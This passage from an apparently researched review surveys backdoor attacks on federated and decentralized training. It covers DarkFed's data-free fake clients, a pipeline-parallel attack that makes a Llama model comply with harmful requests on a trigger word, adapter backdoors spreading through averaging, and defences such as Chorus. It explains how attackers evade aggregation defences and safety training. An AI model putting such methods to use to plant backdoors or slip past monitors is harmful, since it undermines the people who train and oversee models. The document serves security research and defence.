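Clean accuracy hardly depended on the inputs, varying by 0.27 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 1.03 on CIFAR-100 and 0.74 on road signs. Noise preserved it almost as well as real photographs did, but the backdoor was weaker. Li and colleagues suspect that noise drawn from the narrow bell curve has too little variety, since most of its pixels are close to medium brightness. A model that has seen the trigger only on nearly uniform grey noise may not associate it as strongly with the target when the background is a real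 picture.

### Results in the federation

The federated experiments had 100 clients, 20 of them fake. The server picked 20 clients at random in each round, so on average four were fake. The fake clients trained on road signs to attack the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, and on CIFAR-100 to attack the road-sign model. Li and colleagues did not substitute one CIFAR dataset for the other because the two are so similar. The attacker knew nothing about the honest clients' data or individual updates, or about which defence the server used.

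Training on substitute data produces updates that look unlike honest ones, and Li and colleagues write that existing defences easily stop a fake client that submits them unaltered. Their fake clients therefore also imitate honest updates in size, direction and similarity to other updates, which are the properties that defences check. They report no experiment without the imitation, so their results don't show how much of the attack's success depends on it.

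The success rate approached 100% within about 20 rounds on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and about ten rounds on road signs. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on the two CIFAR datasets and by one to three points on road signs. Li and colleagues then compared the attack on CIFAR-10 with model replacement and 3DFed, whose malicious clients had real task data. They used five aggregation rules: plain averaging; norm clipping; FLAME and RFLBAT, which both look for outlying updates; and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to updates that resemble one another.

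| Aggregation rule | Model replacement | 3DFed | DarkFed, with road signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.16% | 99.85% | 99.18% |
| Norm clipping | 97.93% | 98.71% | 99.20% |
| FLAME | 9.74% | 99.89% | 98.51% |
| RFLBAT | 8.84% | 96.18% | 99.18% |
| FoolsGold | 9.77% | 98.51% | 98.52% |
| Average | 45.09% | 98.63% | 98.92% |

Average clean accuracy was about 90% for all three attacks. DarkFed's small lead over 3DFed comes almost entirely from results against the RFLBAT defense, which isn't enough to call DarkFed the stronger attack. Fake clients with pictures of road signs did about as well as malicious clients with the real data.

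The share of fake clients made little difference to DarkFed's success rate within the range that Li and colleagues tested. Under FLAME, with 5% of the clients fake, the success rate was 95.85% on CIFAR-10, 94.30% on CIFAR-100 and 99.94% on road signs. At 10% it was at least 97.81% on all three. But they didn't test DarkFed below 5%, even though the older attacks had failed at 1%, and they didn't test the older attacks at 5%. The experiments therefore support using fake clients to raise the attacker's share, but they don't show that DarkFed needs fewer malicious clients than other attacks.

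Random noise has had only one federated test, on CIFAR-10 with noise drawn from the wide bell curve. The backdoor's success rate approached 90%, compared with at least 98.5% for road signs. The model's accuracy stayed around 90%. Nobody appears to have tried the two weaker kinds of noise in a federation, where averaging might reduce their success further.

### What the tests leave open

A rate of 90% means slightly less than it seems because of the way Li and colleagues count. If $b$ is the share of test images that already belong to the target class and $s$ is the success rate on all the others, the reported rate is

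$$r = b + (1-b)\,s$$

provided that the model still recognises the target class. On CIFAR-10, $b$ is 10%. A reported 90% then corresponds to a real success rate of 88.9%, and 98.5% corresponds to 98.3%, so the high rates barely change. The correction matters more for the low ones: model replacement's 9.74% under FLAME is no better than chance.

A more serious limit is that the federation began with a pre-trained model, which already had an accuracy of 90.15% on CIFAR-10, 79.01% on CIFAR-100 and 93.08% on road signs. Li and colleagues justify this by saying that an attacker only has to succeed when the model is close to convergence, which is reasonable for a project that keeps training a mature model. But the method copies the current model's answers, and the experiments don't cover early training, when those answers are poor. At that stage, fake clients would hold the global model back while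 honest clients tried to improve it, which could make the fake clients noticeable or let honest training overwrite the backdoor.

They also used only small pictures, and the three tasks share basic visual features, since photographs of objects and road signs all contain edges, shadows and patches of colour. Noise also worked, which suggests that these features aren't essential, at least for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Lv and colleagues' results with film reviews and census records make it plausible that substitute data would work for other federated tasks, but those attacks were on models that had already been trained.

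The attack was also tested against a fixed set of five rules. One was plain averaging, which isn't a defence, and the other four rely on properties of updates that the fake clients imitate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that new defences may rely on something else. FLTrust, an older rule that wasn't among the five, already does, and a client that has never seen the task might find it difficult to match the server's own reference update.

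### Training images generated from the shared model

A malicious client can also generate substitutes for the missing data from the global model, as Liu and colleagues did from a model that had already been trained. The server sends out an updated copy in every round, so the client can keep improving its images as the model improves. *DaBA*, by Chen and colleagues, uses a similar method with a malicious server, but a client has less control over the result than a server does.

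Mei, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Inference-Empowered Stealthy Backdoor Attack on Federated Learning under Non-IID Scenarios*, studied federations where each client has only some of the classes, such as hospitals that treat different diseases. They used a generative adversarial network, which normally consists of a generator that turns random numbers into images and a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. An attacker without real images can't train the second network, so the global model takes its place. The generator learns to make images that the global model classifies confidently and that are spread over many classes. The attacking client also feeds a few generated images back into the federation's training under a false label, which makes later generated images clearer.

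They describe how unevenly the data is spread with an index

$$HI = 1 - \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of classes each client holds and $N$ is the total. The index is 0 when every client has all the classes and 1 when each has only one. In the experiments, 100 clients trained for 500 rounds on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 or faces from YouTube videos. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, and the server chose at least one of them in every round.

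Ordinary backdoor attacks worked less well as the index rose. Adding the generated images raised their success rates by 20% to 60% when the data was most unevenly spread. Mei and colleagues also made a backdoor that affects only chosen classes, such as those of a competitor's customers, but its success rate was lower.

| Dataset | One class affected | Three classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|---|
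| MNIST (digits) | 81% | 76% | 74% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78% | 75% | 65% |
| YouTube faces | 71% | 68% | 59% |

Accuracy on the main task fell by one to five percentage points. Each of these attackers still has real examples of its own classes, so they aren't data-free.

Mei and colleagues argue that when an attacker lacks some classes, the trigger works only on the classes used in backdoor training. This seems to conflict with Lv and colleagues' view that the background hardly matters. If Mei and colleagues' explanation were always true, training on road signs could never make a model react to a trigger on a picture of a cat. The difference may be due to variety, since the road-sign dataset has 43 classes and Mei and colleagues' attackers might have only a few. It may also arise because Lv and colleagues' method copies the clean model's scores, while an ordinary attack trains on fixed labels. Mei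 and colleagues didn't compare their generated images with unrelated photographs, which would have helped to resolve the conflict and might have shown that the generator was unnecessary.

Mei and colleagues also describe PoisonGAN (2020), an older attack that needs no access to the training data. They say it can recreate only one class and works only if the members of that class look alike, as handwritten copies of the same digit do. They tested their own method in small federations of organisations and leave networks of millions of devices to future work. As a defence, they suggest giving clients less access to the global model during training, but this would be hard to combine with ordinary federated averaging.

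FakeBA uses fake clients that simulate normal updates without real data while adjusting the trigger and the model's weights together during training. *Data Free Backdoor Attacks*, by Cao and colleagues, describes it briefly but gives no success rates. That paper shares authors with the FakeBA paper, *Backdoor Attack for Federated Learning with Fake Clients*. In Fang and Chen's earlier experiments, adjusting the trigger contributed far more than flipping signs did, so it may also help fake clients. However, an attacker who adjusts the trigger this way can't choose its pattern freely.

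### Competing claims to be first

Li and colleagues call DarkFed the first data-free backdoor attack in federated learning and write that all existing attacks depend on data from the main task. PoisonGAN and DaBA both came earlier, and each avoids collecting task data by generating it from the shared model. Li and colleagues' claim therefore holds only if this generated data counts as task data. One could argue that it does, because the shared model was trained on the clients' examples. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that DarkFed appears to be the earliest dated attack in which fake clients implant a federated backdoor with unrelated pictures or noise. Even this is uncertain, because Cao and colleagues cite FakeBA without a date and mention it before DarkFed, which they call the first "comprehensive" data-free scheme.

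Cao and Gong describe *MPAF* as the first attack based on fake clients, and *Fabricated Flips*, by Huang, Zhao and colleagues, presents a data-free attack on federated learning. Both attacks lower the model's accuracy without implanting a backdoor.

The same disagreement exists outside federated learning. Lv and colleagues count as data-free the attack by Liu and colleagues, TrojanNet, which adds a separate branch to the victim's network, and DBIA, which is limited to vision transformers. But Cao and colleagues, whose stricter standard rules out substitute data, call their own attack the first data-free one that leaves a network's architecture unchanged. By that standard, DarkFed isn't data-free either, even when it uses noise.

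### Later work

No independent team appears to have published a replication of DarkFed in 2025 or 2026. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark that runs federated backdoor attacks and defences under common conditions on three datasets with three kinds of network, found that popular attacks and defences both did worse than originally reported, which is a general reason for caution. It also found that malicious clients often need so much extra training time that a server could catch them with a deadline. A DarkFed client has to train on its substitute data, copy the clean model and imitate honest updates all at once, so a deadline is an obvious defence to test against it.

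Wan, Ning and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DarkFed, later proposed a defence in *MARS*. They single out 3DFed, whose clients have real data, as the attack that made existing defences ineffective. Newer attacks often assume real data too. In *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026), which uses natural-looking objects as triggers, every malicious client has clean, correctly labelled task images to keep the model accurate.

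Research on free-riders, who want the finished model but contribute nothing real to it, gives some indirect support for the idea that clients can take part without data. In *Deceptive Synthetic Updates* (2025), free-riders generate realistic synthetic datasets, train on them and submit the resulting updates as if they came from genuine data. These updates need only look plausible, whereas a DarkFed client's updates must also implant a backdoor in the global model.

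## What changes when strangers' machines jointly train a language model?

The fake clients in *DarkFed* received the whole model in every round, but a volunteer's machine in the middle of a pipeline gets only its own few layers and the activations and gradients that pass through them. The machine has no readable prompts or answers and no copy of the training set.

A machine in the middle of the model doesn't see the training text, but it does handle values computed from it. *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that an adversary can recover training inputs from gradients in a few iterations. The machines at the two ends see more, because the first works with the prompts and the last with the intended answers. Ersoy and colleagues excluded both ends from their attack because an attacker there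 could simply tamper with the text.

Volunteers have already trained models in pipelines, where each machine holds only part of the model. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists runs with 7.5 billion parameters in September 2025, 8 billion in May 2026 and 13 billion in September 2026, the last as a systems test. The first used more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards, according to Pluralis. Most internet training so far has instead given every peer the full model, as Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* notes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the decentralized models it examined, which had up to 40 billion parameters, had used about 1,000 times less compute than centrally trained ones.

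### From sabotage to a backdoor

The earliest known attack on a pipeline only damaged the model. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker took over a random middle machine in a fixed share of the training steps. In one version, the machine flipped the sign of every activation it passed on, and in another it sent random noise in place of gradients. The table shows how sign flipping changed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better).

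| Model | Training text | No attack | 30% of steps attacked | 70% of steps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | Wikipedia | 29.77 | 24.82 | 52.37 |
| OPT-350M | Abstracts of papers | 22.61 | 20.90 | 1,383.81 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Abstracts of papers | 35.34 | 28.89 | 843.38 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | Web pages | 53.41 | 988.80 | 3,226.01 |

Some of the models attacked in 30% of steps predicted text better than the clean ones. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, because they had switched off dropout, which normally limits it. The clean models are therefore a weak baseline, but the results for models attacked in 70% of steps leave little doubt that the attack can ruin a model.

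Lu and colleagues also warned that someone could backdoor a pipeline without its training data, and cited Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors as a precedent. They didn't expect defences developed for federated learning to help much. Those defences look for an odd update among many, and a project with a single pipeline has nothing to compare a machine's output with. In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi and colleagues propose a verification method that needs several workers at each stage, and they assume that fewer than half of those workers are malicious.

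Ersoy and colleagues then built such a backdoor. Before the shared training starts, their attacker downloads the public base model and fine-tunes a private copy, changing only the layers that the attacker will later hold. The attacker trains the copy on a public collection of harmful requests, each with a desirable and an undesirable response, and the copy learns to comply when the prompt contains a trigger word and to decline otherwise. The attacker subtracts the base weights from the copy's weights to get the change that produces the backdoor, then adds this change to its own layers during the shared training.

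Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.58 in the attacker's copy, a change of +0.08. Meanwhile, honest training has moved the same weight to 0.53 in the project's model. Adding the attacker's change gives 0.61, which keeps the effects of both kinds of training. Pasting in the copy's layers would instead set the weight to 0.58 and erase the honest training. The attacker also doesn't need the project's data, because adding the change preserves the honest training and the other participants keep training the model on its proper task. By contrast, DarkFed's fake clients had to preserve clean accuracy themselves by imitating the current model.

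The experiment used the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, divided into four stages of four layers each. The attacker held the second stage. The shared training data was conversations about finance. A separate model judged whether responses to harmful requests were safe.

With the trigger in the prompt, the share of safe responses fell from 80% to 6%. Even without an attack, the model trained on finance answered a fifth of the harmful requests, so the reported 94% success rate overstates the attack's effect. The loss on finance conversations hardly changed.

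Ersoy and colleagues then gave the model further safety training, using the desirable responses from the same public collection. The backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. But the same training erased another version of the attack, so whether the backdoor survives depends on how the attacker adds the change.

This evidence comes from one small model, divided into stages in one way. The attacker also knew the base weights and exactly which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues argue that such projects have to make the weights available, because hiding them from the machines that train them would require cryptography that takes too much computation to be practical. But a project that trains a model from scratch has no finished base model on which an attacker could prepare the change. The experiment also had only one machine per stage. In Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter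 run, machines that held the same stage averaged some of their parameters, which would dilute a change made by one of them. Ersoy and colleagues left countermeasures to future work.

They call this the first backdoor attack on pipeline parallelism, though similar attacks exist in split learning, where a client keeps some layers and a server trains the others. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one called Dullahan, in which the server has no access to the client's labels. The server approximates the output of the client's layers with a model of its own, then fine-tunes its own layers to add the backdoor.

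### Learning from strangers' answers

Strangers can also train language models together without exchanging weights or activations. In decentralised reinforcement learning, the machines write answers to questions, share them as text and learn from those that score well. In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) made one of four participants malicious. It submitted correct answers with unwanted material in the working. The scoring rules checked only the format and the final answer, so the honest models learned the unwanted material along with the solution.

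After about 40 iterations, almost all of the honest models' answers to maths problems contained a phrase the attacker had chosen. In another test, the models learned that two and two make five, with a success rate of about 90%. These behaviours need no trigger, so they aren't backdoors in the usual sense. The attacker also isn't short of data, because every participant has the questions. Two defences, one that checks how probable an answer is under the honest model and one that asks a language model to judge it, stopped every attack except padding answers to waste computing time.

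### How averaging spreads a backdoor

People who fine-tune a large language model together usually exchange adapters instead of whole models. In the most common kind, LoRA, the original weights $W_0$ stay fixed and training changes only two small matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the size of the matrices, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) used adapters of about 80 megabytes for models with seven or eight billion parameters. Each of sixteen participants, called nodes, trained an adapter on its own instructions and answers, sent it to three neighbours and averaged it with the three it received.

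One node, which had its own data for the task but never saw anyone else's, trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". By the end of training, its neighbours refused on average between 48% and 63% of requests with the trigger, although none of them had trained on a poisoned example. In one setting, the worst-affected honest node refused 78% of such requests, compared with 5% without an attacker.

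Each neighbour averages four adapters, so a quarter of its new adapter comes directly from the attacker. A round later, a node two steps away receives at least a sixteenth. The attacker contributes again in every round and discards the adapters it receives, so averaging never dilutes its own. If the honest nodes' training did nothing to counter the backdoor, averaging would eventually pull all their adapters to the attacker's values.

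The spread is also easy to miss in an early test. In the setting where the worst node reached 78%, the rate stayed close to normal for the first 12 of 24 rounds and then climbed steeply.

### A defence run by the neighbours

A node with three neighbours can't easily identify an outlier among the adapters it receives, especially when each node's data differs. An earlier detector for peer networks, ARGUS, reconstructs triggers by adjusting the pixels of an image, which doesn't work for text. In Chorus, the defence by Biswas and colleagues, each node instead queries the adapters it receives and compares results with the other nodes that received them.

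The first test relies on language models' tendency to copy examples in their prompt. Each recipient prompts the adapter with a few answered instructions, including one that pairs an arbitrary word such as "Placid" with a refusal, and then a new instruction containing that word. A backdoored adapter is far more likely than a clean one to copy the refusal, even though "Placid" isn't the attacker's trigger. The recipients each run the test with 30 prompts and share their scores. They then decide by majority vote whether to reject the adapter.

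The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The recipients collect phrases that keep appearing in its answers when the examples contain no refusal. They then measure how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example:

$$\Delta(\theta, y) = \text{average of } \left[\ell_\theta(y \mid \text{shown}) - \ell_\theta(y \mid \text{not shown})\right]$$

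Here $y$ is the phrase, $\theta$ the adapter and $\ell_\theta$ the phrase's average log-probability per token. An example of the phrase makes a clean adapter much more likely to produce it. An adapter that has memorised the phrase was already likely to produce it, so the example changes little. For one recovered refusal, $\Delta$ was 1.07 for the recipients' own adapters and −0.08 for the attacker's. The ratio of the second to the first is −0.07, and Chorus rejects an adapter when this ratio is below 0.1. The attackers' ratios never exceeded 0.024. Honest participants' ratios were mostly near 1, but the lowest was 0.110, uncomfortably close to the threshold.

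A node stops using adapters from a neighbour that fails repeatedly, but rechecks that neighbour later in case it was honest. Biswas and colleagues compared Chorus with AlignIns, a method they adapted from federated learning that looks for unusual updates, and with an ideal defence that is given the attacker's identity. The success rates are averages over the attacker's neighbours.

| Model and dataset | No defence | AlignIns | Chorus | Ideal defence | Honest adapters rejected by AlignIns | Honest adapters rejected by Chorus |
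|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 48.15% | 22.96% | 1.85% | 1.67% | 37.30% | 0.10% |
| Llama-2-7B, Dolly | 52.96% | 0.37% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 34.26% | 2.58% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.59% | 1.11% | 2.22% | 1.67% | 34.95% | 2.81% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.00% | 0.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.65% | 4.66% |

AlignIns also usually stopped the backdoor, but it discarded more than a third of the honest adapters. Chorus caught the attacker's adapter in every round. In the one setting where Biswas and colleagues tried Chorus's two tests separately, each missed 8% to 10% of the attacker's adapters.

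Chorus adds only 404 bytes of communication per update, but training takes 3.0 to 4.1 times as long, mostly because the nodes generate so much text. It also requires a majority of every node's neighbours to be honest, so when each node has three neighbours, only one of them can be an attacker. Chorus withstood three attackers among the 16 nodes, placed so that no honest node had more than one of them as a neighbour.

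Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew the words used in the first test and trained against it. By round 15, this attacker's adapter passed the first test with all three recipients but still failed the second. They ran this experiment only once and didn't report an attacker who trained against the second test. Both tests look specifically for refusals. The backdoor in Ersoy and colleagues' pipeline instead makes a model comply with requests it should refuse, so Chorus might not detect a similar backdoor in an adapter.

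### Attacks through the server and public data

A central server can compare everyone's updates, but common filters may still fail on language models. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with ten clients, up to four of which were malicious and used their own poisoned data. In one test on Llama 2, the trigger made the model respond negatively 92% of the time without a defence, 84% with FLAME and 94% with FreqFed, which looks for unusual frequency patterns in updates. FedGraph reduced the rate to zero by comparing clients with one another, on the theory that attackers who share a goal send unusually similar updates. The theory may not apply to a lone attacker, since no other client shares its goal.

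Such a defence is no use if the server is malicious. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a server without any client data could make a medical question-answering model recommend a particular clinic when a user adds a certain question. The server fine-tunes the model itself after training has finished. The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with four clients. Another language model graded the ordinary answers from 0 to 10.

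| What the server trained on | Attack success rate | Grade for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | – | 7.69 |
| Examples written by a language model | 93% | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32% | 5.75 |
| Examples rebuilt from clients' updates | 95% | 7.41 |
| The clients' own data | 95% | 7.47 |

To rebuild examples, the server works out from the updates which words the clients' data probably contained, and a language model writes plausible questions and answers around them. Using as little as 5% of the updates gave success rates of 90% to 100% on the two datasets tested. Like the server in *DaBA*, this one does not collect the clients' data but uses what training reveals about it.

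Zhu and colleagues conclude that an effective attack needs data that matches the clients', which seems to contradict *DarkFed*, where road signs and random noise worked. Imitation of the clean model, which Lv and colleagues had found crucial for preserving accuracy, may explain the difference. Zhu and colleagues do not report testing such imitation, so substitute data might work better than their results suggest. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also describes an attack, CBA, that put backdoors into six public adapters without their original training data.

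Secure aggregation did not stop the server, which could learn enough about the data from the sum of the updates. But these federations had only four or six clients, and a sum over thousands might reveal less. Adding noise to the updates also failed to stop the attack, and it reduced the clean model's grade from 7.69 to 3.69. The main adapter experiments used ranks of 512 and 1,024, far above the rank of 8 in Biswas and colleagues' study. The success rate on Llama had already fallen to 72–75% at rank 512, so the attack may be weaker against the small adapters that many projects use.

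An attacker may not need to join the project to plant a backdoor. In Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, the server and all ten clients are honest, but some clients unknowingly train on public data that an outsider has poisoned. The outsider needs no access to the clients' private data, their updates or the model. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, spread across all the clients, the backdoor worked on 93% to 99.5% of triggered questions in two language models. With 2% poisoned, it still worked on more than 70%.

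In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the defences Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success rate near zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data. Both failed once most clients did, because a typical update then carried the backdoor. These results are less bleak than the researchers' description of existing defences as fundamentally ineffective in this setting.

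## How many participants must an attacker control, and how long does the backdoor last?

Many of the attackers described so far controlled a tenth or more of the participants. That is easy to arrange in a simulation with 100 clients, but in an app with a billion users it would mean compromising at least 100 million phones. An attacker with a much smaller share is rarely selected for a training round, so the backdoor has to last until the attacker is selected again.

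### The case that laboratory attacks assume too much

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, compared published attacks with the way companies run federated learning. Earlier work on lowering a model's accuracy typically assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic in systems with thousands to billions of devices if the attacker can only tamper with a device's data, and at most 0.01% if the attacker has to break into the device and rewrite its updates.

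Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 100,000 phones to control 0.01% of them. At the paper's price of about $25 per phone, that would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to avoid malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with such access could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer might control at least 10% of installations, but could probably control the server as well.

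Random selection further weakens an attacker who controls only a small share of the clients. In their largest experiment, 34,000 clients trained a model to recognise handwritten characters, and the server picked 50 clients in each of 500 rounds. If 0.01% of the clients are malicious, the server picks one about every 200 rounds, or two or three times in the whole run. The table shows the model's accuracy under plain averaging.

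| Task | Clients | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% rewrite their updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper calls plain averaging "highly robust" on this evidence, which is hard to reconcile with losses of nine or ten points from so few clients. The figures are also uncertain. Elsewhere, the paper reports that accuracy on handwritten characters fell by about five points for poisoned data and two for rewritten updates. The last CIFAR-10 figure can't describe a fixed group of attackers, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

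The results with simple defences are more convincing. Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean (which drops the highest and lowest values of each weight before averaging) each kept the loss to one point or less at these shares. In a 5,000-round run where 0.1% of clients rewrote their updates, the loss was under five points with norm clipping and zero with the other two.

However, all of these attacks were designed to lower accuracy on every input, so the results are weak evidence about backdoors. Lowering overall accuracy means counteracting everything the model learns from honest clients, whereas a backdoor can use behaviour that their data barely affects. According to an appendix to the paper, simple mislabelling can insert a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences, but it hardly affects overall accuracy. In Bagdasaryan and colleagues' Reddit experiment, controlling 0.01% of users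 was enough for about 50% backdoor accuracy, though without norm clipping.

### What fake clients save the attacker

Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the project keeps out fake accounts. They write that if an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, the company should improve its security checks before deploying federated learning.

Cao and Gong make the opposite assumption in *MPAF*. Their attacker runs emulated phones, many on a single computer, so there is no need to break into real devices or get past their malware scanners. Without using any training data, each fake client receives the global model and returns a greatly enlarged update that points towards a useless, randomly initialised model.

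When the server used plain averaging, adding ten fake clients to 1,000 genuine ones reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. When it used trimmed mean, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy on shopping records by 32%, while two cruder attacks lowered it by at most 4%. On pictures of clothing, combining norm clipping with trimmed mean still left accuracy no higher than 68%, compared with 85% without an attack. Selecting only 1% of clients in each round, rather than all of them, made little difference. These attacks, too, only lowered accuracy, and Cao and Gong left a backdoor version to future work.

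In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compare the cost of compromising genuine clients with the cost of creating fake ones. They assume that control of a hacked device costs $1 and that only one device in 100 runs the target app. An attacker who needs 100 genuine clients must therefore buy control of 10,000 devices, while any device will do for a fake client. They also tested a mixed attack that takes over a few genuine clients and uses their pictures to generate training data for many fake ones. The table shows how many percentage points each attack reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by when about 10% of clients were malicious.

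| Aggregation rule | 112 fake clients ($112) | 5 compromised, 106 fake ($500) | 100 compromised clients ($10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of each weight | 27.0 | 42.6 | 43.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 39.8 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Norm clipping, strict limit | 26.3 | 34.1 | 37.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.3 | 47.8 | 49.3 |

Fake clients did less damage but were far cheaper. A little real data removed almost all of the difference in damage, and it made the attack succeed against Multi-Krum, where it had otherwise failed. But the fake clients used *MPAF*, while the other two attackers used a stronger method that adapts to the aggregation rule and needs examples of honest updates, so the comparison measures the combined effect of data and method. When the server used Multi-Krum or trimmed mean, it also knew exactly how many clients were malicious, which a real server would not know.

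These results also don't show that Multi-Krum would stop a backdoor from fake clients. The fake clients in *DarkFed* sent updates that imitated honest ones, and Li and colleagues didn't test them against Multi-Krum.

### What enrolment checks would cost

The number of fake clients an attacker needs grows with the size of the project. To make up a share $s$ of all clients when there are $N$ genuine ones, the attacker has to add

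$$F = \frac{s}{1-s}\,N$$

The table shows this calculation for a 5% share, using rough assumed prices of $1 per hacked device and $25 per phone.

| Genuine clients | Fake clients needed | Cost at $1 each | Cost if each must be a real phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 53 | $53 | About $1,300 |
| 1 billion | About 53 million | $53 million | About $1.3 billion |

Requiring a real phone for each client would make this attack impractical for almost anyone targeting the largest apps, but it would barely protect a project with 1,000 clients. In a small project, a few fake clients can be enough. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) cites an experiment in which two fake clients made the final model read 96.2% of handwritten 1s as 7s. The survey mentions limiting how many new clients can join per round as one barrier to adding fake clients.

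A small project can check identities instead. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) describes a system in which an attacker can create any number of accounts, but the registry does not authorise them and the server discards their updates. Someone has to vouch for every participant, which is feasible for a group of hospitals. An open volunteer project like *Covenant-72B* would have to become less open to use this approach.

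A client that passes an identity check can still be malicious. Identity checks also achieve little if the server weights clients by the amount of data they report, because a verified client can overstate that amount to gain influence. Weighting all clients equally, as *BackFed* does, prevents this.

### More attackers or a split trigger?

Xie and colleagues compared several clients that each used part of a trigger with a single client that used the whole trigger. *SoK*, a November 2026 study by Lian, Zeng and Wang, added a comparison in which four clients each use the whole trigger. None of the 19 earlier studies they reviewed had included this comparison.

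Each run had 100 clients, and the server picked ten of them per round. In the main setting, the attackers could take part for 200 rounds, followed by 100 rounds of honest training. The 875 runs covered several image datasets and networks.

| Change to the attack | Average effect on the attack success rate |
|---|---|
| From one attacker to four, all using the whole trigger | +7.5 to +64.6 points in the main experiment |
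| From one attacker to 14, all using the whole trigger | +48.7 to +83.4 points |
| From the whole trigger to pieces, with the same attackers | −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were tuned equally |

Adding attackers helped the attack in every repetition of every configuration. Splitting the trigger sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, depending partly on where the pieces were in the image. Splitting did not consistently help when the pieces were closely spaced, as in the original attack.

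Lian and colleagues also recreated the original experiment with enlarged updates. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who submitted one enlarged update, much as Xie and colleagues had found. But four attackers with the whole trigger did better still, with a lead of 22.8 points, and a single attacker who submitted four updates came within 6.1 points of them. So the success rate depended on how many poisoned updates entered the average, whether they came from four clients or one.

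Papers usually state an attack's strength as a percentage of clients, which can therefore be misleading. Two attackers with the same share may participate in very different numbers of rounds, especially if one experiment selects clients at random and the other includes the attackers in every round. *SoK* tested only patches on images, with five repetitions per configuration, so the exact effect sizes may not carry over to other tasks.

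### When a few clients are badly affected

A small group of attackers may also look harmless because researchers usually report a backdoor's average success rate across clients. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, measured it separately for each honest client. If a backdoor works 75% of the time for 15% of clients and 5% of the time for the rest, the average is only 15.5%, despite the serious problem for the first group. Success rates differ because clients have different data and may adapt the shared model to it.

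In the CollaPois attack, the compromised clients pool their data, train one backdoored model and all pull the global model towards it. Honest clients' updates differ more from one another when their data differs, so a small group pulling in one direction has more influence. With 0.5% of clients compromised, the backdoor succeeded more than 70% of the time on 15% of the honest clients, even with robust aggregation. Clients whose data resembled the attackers' were most at risk.

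This is good evidence that the average can understate the harm, but it doesn't settle what share of clients an attacker could realistically control. The attackers rewrite their clients' updates, and 0.5% is 50 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest for attackers who do this. At that share, an attacker would need only a few dozen malicious clients in a federation of a few thousand, but five million in Google's keyboard federation.

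### How honest training wears a backdoor away

A backdoor can fade after the attacker leaves because the honest clients keep training the same weights, and some defences rely on this. Suppose the honest clients' data favours a value of 0.50 for one weight, and the attacker has moved it to 0.90. If each honest round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, the weight falls to 0.64 after ten rounds and 0.55 after 20. If the honest clients hardly use that weight and each round closes only a hundredth of the gap, it is still at 0.83 after 20 rounds.

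In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) used this idea to explain why some backdoors outlast others. They defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds its accuracy takes to fall below a threshold, usually 50%, after the attacker leaves. In their main example, a next-word predictor learned to complete sentences about groups of people with insults. The server picked ten of the federation's 8,000 devices each round and clipped large updates.

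| Attack | Rounds above 50% | Later course |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor | 11 | Fell to zero by round 24 |
| Neurotoxin | 67 | Stayed above zero for more than 170 rounds |

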